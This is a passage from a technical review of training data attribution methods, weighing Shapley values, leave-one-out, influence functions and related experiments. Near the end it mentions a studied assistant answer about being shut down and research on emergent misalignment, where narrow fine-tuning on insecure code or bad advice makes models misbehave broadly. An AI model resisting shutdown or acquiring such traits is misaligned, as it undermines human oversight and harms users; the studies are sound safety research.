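Wang, Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. They consider rules that use only the Shapley values to decide which of two sets of examples has the higher utility. For any such rule, the lowest chance of being right when the first set is at least as good and the lowest chance when the second is better add up to at most 1, which is the total for tossing a coin. This is because, for any list of Shapley values and any two sets, one utility function favours the first set and another favours the second, and both produce those values. A similar result holds for leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf.

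This is a worst case over every conceivable utility function, and real training is more regular. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore also describe conditions under which Shapley values select the best data. In one, the examples divide into good and bad, and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the utility of any set. Keeping as many top-ranked examples as there are good ones is then the best choice of that size. In another, the utility has the form

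U(S) = f(w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the examples in S)

where each example has a fixed weight wᵢ and f never decreases. Shapley values then pick the best set of any size. Some simple kernel classifiers have this form when the utility is correctness on a single query. FreeShap's regression generally doesn't, because it corrects for overlap between examples. In the earlier case with two points that disagree, N lowered the prediction on its own but raised it when P was present. No fixed weight can do both.

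Their experiments with logistic regression fit this account. For each subset size, they compared the Shapley choice with 50,000 random subsets. On clean data, the Shapley choice was at best slightly better than the average random subset and sometimes worse. After they flipped a large share of the labels, it came close to or beat the best random subset.

They also propose a check that needs no further training runs. It fits the formula above to the utilities already sampled for the Shapley calculation. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, selection tended to be better when the fit was closer, and the outcome was hard to predict when the fit was poor. The check is less reliable for comparing datasets from different domains.

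None of the models in the FreeShap tests is newer than 2023. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) tested gradient scores more recently, though not FreeShap, in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*. They used several methods to choose 5% of a large pool of instructions and responses, fine-tuned on the chosen texts, and averaged the results on five benchmarks. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost relative to a random 5%.

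| Training data | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | +0.62 | +0.11 |
| TracIn | +0.43 | −0.21 |
| LESS | +0.66 | +0.61 |
| CIGA | +2.11 | +1.04 |
| Whole pool | +2.48 | −1.12 |

Qwen3-4B-Base is a small model that Alibaba released in 2025. LESS compares gradients after adjusting them for the Adam optimiser. CIGA, Gu and colleagues' method, ranks examples using gradients from one middle layer and combines that ranking with text similarity. CIGA's lead over random choice is half as large on Qwen3, the newer model, and its advantage over LESS and TracIn there isn't statistically significant. Using the whole pool gives worse results on Qwen3 than using a random 5%, entirely because of one multilingual question-answering benchmark.

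Accuracy after selection is also weak evidence that a method found the right examples. On HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, the selection methods for Qwen3 all scored between 69.4% and 70.7%, and random choice scored 70.5%. Yet Gu and colleagues found that just rewording the instructions in the validation questions changed most of the examples LESS selected. On average, two of its selections shared only 18% of their combined examples.

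### Finding flipped labels

To test error detection, Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in each training set, then inspected the examples in order from lowest score to highest. FreeShap found the wrong labels earlier than the other methods in 7 of 8 experiments and did about as well in the remaining one. They suggest this is because a wrong label does more harm in a small training set, and Shapley values give small subsets a lot of weight. FreeShap also found flipped labels earlier on Llama 2.

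A dataset with flipped labels is close to the favourable condition that Wang, Yang and colleagues describe, because a correctly labelled example will rarely be worse than a mislabelled one. Success at finding the flipped labels is therefore poor evidence that the same scores can rank correctly labelled examples. Random flips may also be easier to find than real mistakes, which people probably make more often on ambiguous examples.

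*DETAIL* reports a similar test for demonstrations. Each of 100 prompts had 20 demonstrations, four of them with wrong labels. The method ranked the demonstrations by self-influence, which measures how badly each one fits a regression on the model's hidden states. On Llama-2-13b and Vicuna-7b, checking the demonstrations in this order found the wrong labels much earlier than leave-one-out, which did about as well as random inspection and took about ten times as long. On Mamba, which has a different architecture, detection was close to random for two of the four datasets.

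Leave-one-out may have done poorly because deleting a mislabelled demonstration changed the model's loss on the query very little. That doesn't make it a worse explanation. Self-influence doesn't involve the query, so it can't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

In training data, too, a search for suspicious examples may easily find a mislabelled review of a horror film that has no effect on how the model classifies a romantic comedy, and miss an ordinary, correctly labelled review that has a large effect.

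### Removing demonstrations

Test influence, *DETAIL*'s other score, does involve a query. In the simplest demonstration, a small transformer received nine images of handwritten 0s and 1s, each paired with a letter that stood for the digit. Removing the five highest-scoring images took away most of the 0s, and the model then misread a 0. It still answered correctly after the five lowest-scoring images were removed instead, which left three 0s.

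Larger models showed the same pattern. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7b after removing 10 of 20 demonstrations.

| Task | Highest scores removed | Random removal | Lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 0.380 | 0.535 | 0.675 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.670 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 0.435 | 0.540 | 0.670 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.145 | 0.360 | 0.525 |

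These differences are large, but DETAIL's scores use the query's correct answer. High-scoring demonstrations tend to have the same label as the query, so removing them leaves mostly demonstrations with other labels. That may be why accuracy on the four news topics fell to 0.145, below the 0.25 that guessing would give. Deleting demonstrations with the query's label might have had a similar effect, but the experiment compares DETAIL only with random removal.

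A stricter test, which *DETAIL* calls curation, hides the final queries from the scoring. It adds up each demonstration's scores over 20 labelled validation examples, removes the 10 demonstrations with the lowest totals, and measures accuracy on 120 other queries. In the main version of this experiment, five of the 20 demonstrations start with wrong labels. These are the results of a comparison between methods on Vicuna-7b:

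| Task | DETAIL | Datamodel | Text similarity | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 0.747 | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.654 |
| SST-2 | 0.607 | 0.477 | 0.460 | 0.469 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.555 | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.457 |
| AG News | 0.412 | 0.373 | 0.355 | 0.379 |

DETAIL performs best on all four tasks. On SST-2 it took about 5 seconds, compared with 713 for the datamodel, which reruns the model on many prompts. These results are the best evidence for DETAIL as a practical tool, because the scores were computed without the final queries.

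The comparison with the datamodel is less fair than it looks, because the 12-minute run that barely beat random removal may have used too few prompts. Chang and Jia needed at least 10,000 prompts for their datamodel, although they were choosing from much larger pools, so 20 demonstrations should need fewer.

Absolute accuracy is also low. On both sets of film reviews, random removal gives accuracy below 0.5, the level expected from guessing between two labels. The model may sometimes have answered with something other than the two permitted letters. If so, part of the gain from curation could come from more answers in the right format.

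Demonstrations chosen using scores from Vicuna-7b's hidden states also improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5, whose hidden states aren't public, by an average of 17.9 points over random removal. The gain ranged from 6.8 points on AG News to 27 on Rotten Tomatoes, with only 20 test queries per trial. GPT-3.5 may use demonstrations much as Vicuna-7b does, but a simpler explanation is that the scores identify poor demonstrations, such as mislabelled ones, which are bad for almost any model. That makes the scores useful for cleaning a prompt, but less credible as an account of one model's reasoning.

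### Changing the order

*DETAIL* also uses self-influence to reorder demonstrations. In a preliminary test on Vicuna-7b, one mislabelled demonstration in a prompt of 20 did more harm near the middle than at either end. For Subj and Rotten Tomatoes, the method therefore puts the two demonstrations with the highest self-influence first and arranges the rest from lowest to highest. For SST-2, it orders them all from highest to lowest.

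| Task | Vicuna-7b, correct labels | Vicuna-7b, three wrong labels | GPT-3.5, correct labels | GPT-3.5, three wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | +2.1 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| SST-2 | +1.4 | +2.3 | −0.7 | +2.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | +2.4 | +2.9 | +0.8 | +2.8 |

The table shows gains in points over a random order. On Vicuna-7b they range from 1.4 to 3.0, with standard errors of about 0.6 to 1.1. The rules came from trends in the same three datasets, so a new dataset might need a different rule, which a user would have to find by experiment.

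On GPT-3.5, reordering helped when some labels were wrong but gave no reliable gain on clean prompts. *DETAIL* attributes this to GPT-3.5 being a stronger model that depends less on order. Earlier work suggests another reason. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that order alone could shift accuracy from random guessing to nearly the best known, even in the largest models of the time, and that an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another. A rule developed on Vicuna-7b could therefore miss the good orders for GPT-3.5 even if GPT-3.5's accuracy depends heavily on order. Moving a wrong label to a less harmful position may transfer more easily.

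*Order Matters* (2025) supports this second explanation. It compares how much accuracy varies with the order of the demonstrations and with which ones are chosen. It finds that order is still important and that a generally good order is hard to identify. Well-chosen demonstrations often did badly in a poor order. This complicates the removal tests, because deleting 10 of 20 demonstrations also changes the positions of those that remain. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem when comparing methods, but not when explaining a single answer.

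### Letters in place of labels

*DETAIL* uses arbitrary letters as labels. This makes it a clean test of in-context learning, but also makes the labels far more important than they may be in an ordinary prompt.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much models rely on correct labels when the labels keep their usual meaning. They gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, this usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks. Random labels are sometimes correct by chance, so they also made every label wrong. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J then lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

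Other features of the demonstrations often mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of input and the format.

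In *DETAIL*'s experiments with letters as labels, corrupting three of 20 labels lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points on Vicuna-7b and by 8 to 11 points on GPT-3.5. This is more than most of Min and colleagues' models lost when all their labels were random. The letters are one likely cause, since a model that can't use the meaning of "positive" has to rely on the examples. The newer models may also depend more on labels. Because the two sets of experiments used different kinds of labels and different models, comparing them can't separate these causes.

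*DETAIL* examines only language models from 2023. A more informative test would repeat the removal experiments on a current model, once with letters as labels and once with the normal labels. If labels still matter little when they keep their meaning, DETAIL could correctly identify a mislabelled demonstration that has almost no effect on the model's answer.

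## Whether scores stay the same across data samples, training runs and methods

A developer may leave a film review out of every later training set because its negative score marks it as harmful. This only makes sense if the score would still be negative with different reviews in the training set, a different random seed, and another reasonable attribution method. Scores for demonstrations may also change, since reordering the demonstrations in a prompt can change the model's answer.

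### Resampling the rest of the data

Wang and colleagues judge how stable a score is by its sign. They keep one training example fixed, draw the other n − 1 at random from the same source, and compute the fixed example's score. A method is β-robust for that example if the score has the wrong sign with probability β, so a smaller β is better.

β is defined only for examples that have a right sign. For each subset size k, let τₖ be the average gain in accuracy, over many random datasets, from adding the example to k others. The example is consistently helpful if τₖ is never negative, and consistently harmful if τₖ is always negative. Other examples have no right sign, so β is undefined for them. One such example is N in the earlier two-point case, which hurt on its own but helped alongside P.

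Let δₖ be the variance of the gain at size k from one random dataset to another. The theorem sets an upper limit on β for each kind of score:

Shapley value: β ≤ (average of δₖ over all sizes) / (average of τₖ over all sizes)²

Leave-one-out: β ≤ δₙ₋₁ / τₙ₋₁²

For a consistently helpful example, the proof goes as follows:

1. The example's Shapley value averages its gains over all subset sizes, so its mean over random datasets, μ, is the average of the τₖ.
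2. The sign is wrong only if the score is negative, which puts it more than μ below its mean.
3. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that any random quantity lies at least t from its mean to its variance divided by t². Setting t = μ gives the denominator.
4. The gains at different sizes may be correlated, but the covariance of two quantities is never more than the average of their variances. The variance of the Shapley value is therefore at most the average of the δₖ, which gives the numerator.
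5. Leave-one-out uses only the gain at size n − 1, so its mean is τₙ₋₁ and its variance is δₙ₋₁.

The proof for harmful examples is the mirror image. To conclude that the Shapley value has the lower limit, Wang and colleagues need two more assumptions. The first is that the average δₖ is no larger than δₙ₋₁. They support this with an earlier result in which an upper bound on the variance grows with subset size, but a growing bound does not imply that the variance itself grows. The second is that the example's average effect never gets stronger as the subset grows. They checked this on one randomly chosen example, using subsets of up to 300 and three samples per size, and the fitted curve sloped downwards.

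Even if both assumptions hold, a smaller upper limit on β doesn't prove a smaller β. Suppose one score follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Its limit is 1, and it is negative 16% of the time. Another score equals 1 with probability 0.7 and −0.2 with probability 0.3. Its limit is only 0.74, but it is negative 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing the limits is a fair substitute for comparing β because both limits come from the same technique, but that technique can give a much looser limit for one score than for the other.

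Their measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. They scored 50 examples in five random datasets of 500. The typical leave-one-out score had a mean of magnitude 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.0019, while the typical Shapley value had a mean of 0.0012 and a standard deviation of 0.0006. For an example with exactly these values, the limit on the probability would be 0.26 for the Shapley value and 14 for leave-one-out, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

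The leave-one-out means may be pure noise. If each score had a true mean of zero and followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, the average of five scores would typically be about 0.0007 in size, which is larger than the measured 0.0005. For the Shapley values, the same calculation gives 0.0002, far below the measured 0.0012.

### Five datasets and a coin-flip baseline

To estimate how often signs change, Wang and colleagues placed each of 50 examples in five sampled training sets. They counted an example as unstable if any of its five scores differed in sign from the majority. The table gives the percentage of unstable examples, with leave-one-out first and the Shapley value second.

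| Task | 300 examples | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 44 / 56 | 86 / 30 | 38 / 50 | 90 / 46 | 100 / 52 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 44 / 24 | 98 / 18 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 44 | 98 / 36 |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 100 / 26 | 96 / 28 | 92 / 36 | 90 / 48 | 98 / 4 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 98 / 58 | 86 / 56 | 98 / 54 | 78 / 66 | 100 / 48 |

The paper's main text covers the three middle sizes. In all but one setting at these sizes, leave-one-out is unstable for 78% to 100% of examples and the Shapley value for 18% to 66%. The exception is SST-2 with 1,000 examples, where leave-one-out is unstable for 38% of examples and the Shapley value for 50%. At the smallest size, leave-one-out has low instability rates in two more settings, and on SST-2 it is again more stable than the Shapley value.

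Five fair coin flips disagree at least once 93.75% of the time, since only two of the 32 possible outcomes are unanimous. With leave-one-out, 90% to 100% of examples are unstable in 14 of the 20 settings, so its signs there are about as consistent as coin flips. The Shapley value has a much lower share of unstable examples than the coin-flip rate in every setting, but a user who relied on its sign would still often be misled. If every example in a dataset had the same chance of a wrong sign, 18% unstable examples would correspond to an error rate of about 4% per score, and 66% to about 19%.

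The baseline assumes that both signs are equally likely, but Wang and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as positive. Suppose a worthless method gives zero 60% of the time and a random sign otherwise. Its scores then count as positive 80% of the time, and only 67% of examples look unstable. Leave-one-out can easily produce zeros, because removing one example often changes no test prediction. Zeros may explain leave-one-out's three low figures, but the published results don't include how often zeros occurred.

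The size of the test set also limits how small a change in accuracy can be measured. SST-2 has 872 test reviews, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.00115. One training review, labelled positive, reads in part "it's not going to be everyone's bag of popcorn". In five datasets of 2,000 reviews, its leave-one-out scores averaged 0.00023, equivalent to one extra correct answer across all five test runs. Its Shapley value was negative all five times. Wang and colleagues consider the negative sign more sensible because the review is ambiguous, but they chose this case to illustrate the difference between the methods.

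The percentages are rough because all 50 examples shared the same five datasets, so one unusual dataset could flip many signs at once. The largest samples also overlap too much to be a clean test of new data. MRPC has only 3,668 training examples, so two random samples of 3,000 share about 82% of their examples. The RTE sample is as large as the whole training set. If Wang and colleagues drew it without repeats, all five RTE datasets were identical, and something other than the data changed the signs.

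A stable score can still be wrong. For example, a method that labeled every example helpful would have no unstable examples, even if some of them were harmful. Scores can also differ between datasets and all be correct. In the duplicate example, A's leave-one-out score is 0.3 when A is the only training example and zero when A′ and B are also present, and both scores are correct for their datasets. Averaging over many subsets makes the Shapley value more stable partly because it depends less on the particular dataset.

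### Different runs on the same data

Random starting parameters and data order affect both the scores and the retrained models that researchers use to check them. Vary and colleagues list three sources of noise in attribution methods: the particular trained model, TRAK's random projections, and the random sampling used to estimate curvature in EK-FAC. Researchers usually reduce this noise by averaging several independent sets of scores. Averaging ten sets cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth of that in a single set.

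Averaging also makes the score describe new training runs in general rather than the run that produced a given model. Park and colleagues train each of TRAK's models on a different random subset of the data, so the result approximates an average leave-one-out effect over many training sets. They got slightly better results when each model contributed scores for every example, including those it wasn't trained on.

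Benchmark results can miss this kind of noise, because two sets of attribution scores can do equally well on a benchmark and still disagree with each other. If each set has a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects and their errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets is 0.25. *dattri* includes a test in which models with five different seeds gave similar linear datamodeling scores on two image tasks, except for methods that scored close to zero. That result doesn't show whether the attribution scores themselves agreed across seeds.

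Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that the true effect of removing an example varies with the starting parameters and the make-up of the batches, so even a perfect method's scores would vary between training runs. They recommend treating each score as a distribution and checking its variance before trusting it.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training set as determining a probability distribution over the models that training might produce. It defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. Suppose that with example z in the data, every run gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and that without z, half the runs give it 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The mean is 0.6 either way, so averaging over seeds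 would show no influence, even though removing z makes the probability vary between runs.

They therefore propose several measures of influence, including the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes of one set of runs would have to move to match the other. In the example above, the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. Their method for estimating these measures without retraining has three steps:

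1. Train several models on the full data with different seeds.
2. For each one, use unrolling or an influence function to estimate what the same run would have produced without z.
3. Compare the distribution of outputs before and after this adjustment.

In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the mean prediction the most. Removing another changed it only modestly but made the training runs disagree sharply. On handwritten digits, the method found training images whose removal would make runs more alike, and retraining confirmed the prediction. None of the experiments used a language model.

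The framework also offers another explanation for earlier reports that influence functions fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose that removing one text raises the loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.02. To measure the effect with a standard error half its size, a researcher would need 3,200 runs with the text and 3,200 without it. A test with a handful of runs would find almost no correlation between a method's scores and the measured changes in loss, even if the scores were perfect.

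Noise can't be the whole explanation for language models, though. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolled scores approach influence functions as training continues, apart from a component along flat directions of the loss. The proof assumes that training settles at a minimum, which need not be unique, and that the learning rate shrinks suitably. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two kinds of score reached about 0.9 late in training. Developers usually stop training language models well before they settle at a minimum, and more runs don't remove the resulting error.

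MAGIC avoids noise between runs by fixing the seed and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging such scores over many seeds would also answer the question about new runs. The scores for individual runs can't be recovered from the average.

### Influence that changes during training

An example's influence can also change within a single training run. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* using Bayesian influence functions, the sampling method of Kreer and colleagues. This method can score any checkpoint because it doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss.

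Their theory describes a model moving from one kind of solution to another. Let p be the probability of the new solution, and suppose that the losses on the training example and the query differ between the two. With positive again meaning helpful, which reverses their sign, the influence is

average influence within the two solutions + p(1 − p) × (fall in the example's loss) × (fall in the query's loss)

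where each fall is from the old solution to the new one. Suppose both falls are 0.4 and the influence within each solution is −0.01. When p is 0.01, the total is about −0.008, so the example is slightly harmful. When p is 0.5, the total is +0.03, and when p reaches 0.99 it is back to −0.008. Influence can therefore peak during a transition and change sign on either side of it. The peak is highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most.

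Lee, Smith and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning what animals have in common, but hurt once it was learning to tell mammals from birds. They found a similar pattern with leave-one-out retraining when they measured the loss throughout the run. When they removed an example only briefly, the loss changed most if they removed it at the time of its peak influence.

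They then applied the method to Pythia, a set of language models with publicly available checkpoints. Very early in training, learning from opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. Later, as the model learned to tell them apart, learning from one kind made it worse at predicting the other. Learning from tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text increasingly helped the model predict other such tokens until about 30,000 steps, after which the effect weakened. This timing matches earlier work on when Pythia learns to copy such patterns. These results come from scores rather than retraining, but a test on a smaller language model supports them. Giving repeated patterns more weight just as the copying ability began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

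This is a problem for methods that add up an example's effects over a run, such as TracIn and SOURCE. If an example lowers the query's loss by 0.3 early on and raises it by 0.3 later, its total is zero, the same as for an example that never had any effect. The total may fairly summarise the example's overall contribution, but it hides how the example affected the model during training. Keeping the score for each stage as well would solve this. Lee, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner and that its connection to training by gradient descent isn't established.

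### When methods disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families:

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Plain, scaled to length one, adjusted for Adam, adjusted by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| Internal states | Last token's hidden state (RepSim), average hidden state, attention patterns |
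| Embeddings | Two separate models that turn texts into vectors |
| Word overlap | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity |

The comparison covered 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and fact tracing. It used 1,000 randomly chosen texts for each model. Unlike ordinary search, the word-overlap scores count two texts as similar if both overlap with the same other texts.

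For each query, one of their measures takes 2,000 random pairs of texts and uses one method's scores to predict which text in each pair another method ranks higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The only pairs of methods consistently above 0.75 were from the same family. Across families, only combinations of word overlap with embeddings exceeded 0.65. But methods from the same family did not always agree. On general instructions, the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients reached only 0.56, compared with roughly 0.67 to 0.76 on the other tasks.

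Rank correlations over the full set of texts were weaker. Schoenegger and Roth describe the correlations between gradient and embedding methods, and between gradient similarity and Hessian-adjusted scores, as negligible. But gradient similarity predicted the Hessian-adjusted method's choices well, so they conclude that two methods can agree on which of two texts matters more without agreeing on the whole ranking.

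The design of the test suggests another explanation. It fits a logistic regression with one variable and no constant term, so the regression can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. If r is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, then

accuracy ≈ (1 + |r|)/2

An accuracy of 0.8 therefore requires a correlation of about 0.6 or −0.6. The test fits a new regression for each query, so the correlation could be 0.6 for half the queries and −0.6 for the rest, averaging zero while the accuracy stayed at 0.8. If this happened, the two methods often gave opposite results about which texts were helpful, and substituting one for the other would be risky.

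The pattern of agreement was similar across models and tasks, so it probably isn't an accident of one experiment. Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 comparisons of the texts that different methods scored as most similar. BM25 often matched texts because they shared a prompt template. Gradient, hidden-state and embedding methods more often grouped texts by the behaviour they trained. For example, they grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

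### Error or a different question

Disagreement between two methods shows that at least one is wrong only if both estimate the same quantity. For example, two approximations of the same influence function can't both be accurate if they rank the training texts in opposite orders. But BM25 and an influence function can disagree and both be right, because a text may share many words with an answer without having affected it. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can also differ without either being wrong, as in the duplicate example.

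When two methods make different predictions about the same change to the training data, retraining the model can show which is more accurate. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain their models, so their results don't show which methods are accurate. Agreement between methods wouldn't have shown this either, since methods that use the same gradients can share the same errors. Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining methods from different families for a more complete account. Reporting the results side by side would be better than averaging them, because an average of word overlap and estimated influence doesn't measure either.

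Having so many methods also makes it easier to get the answer you want. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose the method that supports a claim and ignore negative results from the others. Suppose a publisher wants to show that its article influenced a chatbot's answer, and each method has a 1% chance of ranking an irrelevant article in its top 1%. With 12 independent methods, the chance that at least one ranks an irrelevant article that high is 11%. Methods from the same family aren't independent, which lowers the chance, but trying different checkpoints, seeds and damping values raises it again. A developer who wants to deny any influence can search for a low score in the same way.

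The best protection is for both sides to agree on the method, the utility and the checkpoint before anyone computes a score, and to publish the results of every method they try. In a serious dispute, they could also repeat the fine-tuning without the article several times, using different seeds, and compare the answers.

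## Use on real model behaviour and by people

Researchers can often fine-tune a model again without a disputed article, but they can rarely repeat the pretraining of a large model. To learn why such a model gave an answer, they therefore rely on case studies. They score a large sample of training texts, read the highest-ranked ones, and judge whether those texts plausibly explain the answer.

### Searching a pretraining corpus

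*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, applied EK-FAC influence functions to four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Many of the outputs it examined were answers from a conversational assistant, such as its refusal to consent to being shut down. A training text's score estimates how much the log-probability of the whole answer would rise if training included one more copy of that text, so a score of 1 would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

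Computing gradients for the entire corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a simple search would repeat this for every query. One of the two shortcuts the researchers tried was the word-matching search mentioned earlier, which left only 10,000 texts to score for each query.

The other shortcut was to score a large unfiltered sample, comparing each text's gradient with those of dozens of queries at once. To fit all the query gradients in memory, the researchers approximated each layer's gradient table as a sum of 32 tables, each the product of one column and one row. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the stored numbers from a million to 64,000. The approximation barely changed the scores. The researchers estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered texts would contain as many highly influential ones as the word search found. They then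 scanned at least 10 million texts of 512 tokens each, which was still a fraction of the corpus.

### Shared words or shared meaning

Later papers give different impressions of which texts influence functions rank highly. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) cites the Anthropic paper as evidence that larger models rely on more abstractly related texts. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) argues that scoring against a single output favours texts with similar wording. The Anthropic results show both patterns, depending on model size and the kind of query. The table describes one influential text per model for five queries, with its score in brackets.

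| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant rejects trading harmlessness for helpfulness | Unrelated text containing "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing safe goals for AI agents (0.126) |
| Joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Text about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit (0.096) |
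| Word problem about selling clips | Lawsuit over the clips on an elevator (0.411) | Worked calculation of average numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Binary search program with meaningless variable names | Text repeating A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search program in Java (0.015) |
| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | Economics text naming the index (0.122) | Economics text naming the index (0.055) |

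In the first four rows, the text that influenced the smallest model shares words or symbols with the query, while the text that influenced the largest model shares the query's subject, style or method. For the shutdown query, the largest model's influential texts included a scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The researchers also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, English texts that influenced the original answers had almost no influence on the translated ones, but this influence across languages grew with model size.

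For facts and quotations, shared words remained important at every model size. When the query was a famous passage, the 100 most influential texts all contained a nearly identical passage. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scoring the middle third of the layers gave the most abstract matches, while scoring the lower or upper third tended to give texts with overlapping words. Studies that save computation by scoring only the last layer may therefore find mostly texts that share words with the query.

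The scores in the table are lower for the larger model. A score of 0.126 corresponds to a rise of about 13% in the probability of a long answer that was already very improbable, so no single text accounts for the answer. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 5 million texts, that 1% is 50,000 texts, which is too many for a person to read.

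### Facts, answers and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used the same kind of influence function to study how models answer questions. They gave 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions to each of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. Because they could make only one pass through the documents, memory limited them to roughly 80 questions per model.

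They then looked for each answer in the 500 highest-ranked documents, using keywords, a larger language model and manual checks. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions for the smaller model, compared with 30% and 0% for the larger model. (The 7.4% is hard to reconcile with the paper's count of two answers, since two out of 40 is 5%.) The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain the lower 30% figure.

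Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents, rather than by retrieving answers. The gap between 55% and 7.4% is weak evidence for this, because far more web pages give the height of Mount Everest than the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), and an answer that isn't in the sample can't rank highly. The researchers found intermediate results in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and equations together, they found only three intermediate results.

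Their evidence about procedures is stronger. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document's influence on one slope question also tended to predict its influence on another. To check whether similar wording caused this, the researchers wrote control questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" These mostly didn't show the same correlation, but some of the correlation between the real questions seemed to come from the format of the worked steps.

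Ruis and colleagues expected influence to be more concentrated in a few documents for facts than for reasoning, but in the larger model it was more concentrated for reasoning. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, and also that noise may explain the result. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top-ranked document was unrelated to the question.

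### From one answer to a trait

A developer investigating a model's malicious answers usually cares about the general tendency more than the exact words of one answer. Concept Influence therefore scores training examples against a direction in the model's hidden states that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the trait from the hidden states.

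If v is the direction and a(query) is the hidden state for the query, the trait's activation is v · a(query). The method puts the gradient of this activation in place of the gradient of the query's loss:

trait score of z = −(gradient of v · a(query))ᵀ H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to g, so with the minus sign, a positive score means the example strengthens the trait.

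Kowal and colleagues tested attribution on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets containing misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the examples with the highest attribution scores, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the answers for each trait from 0 to 100.

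They compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions and two scores that take less compute. Vector Filter is the dot product of v with the hidden state for the training example. Projection Difference is that score minus the same dot product for the answer the model would have given by itself. If the training answer and the model's own answer both activate the trait at 3, Vector Filter gives 3 and Projection Difference gives 0, since the model has little new to learn from the example.

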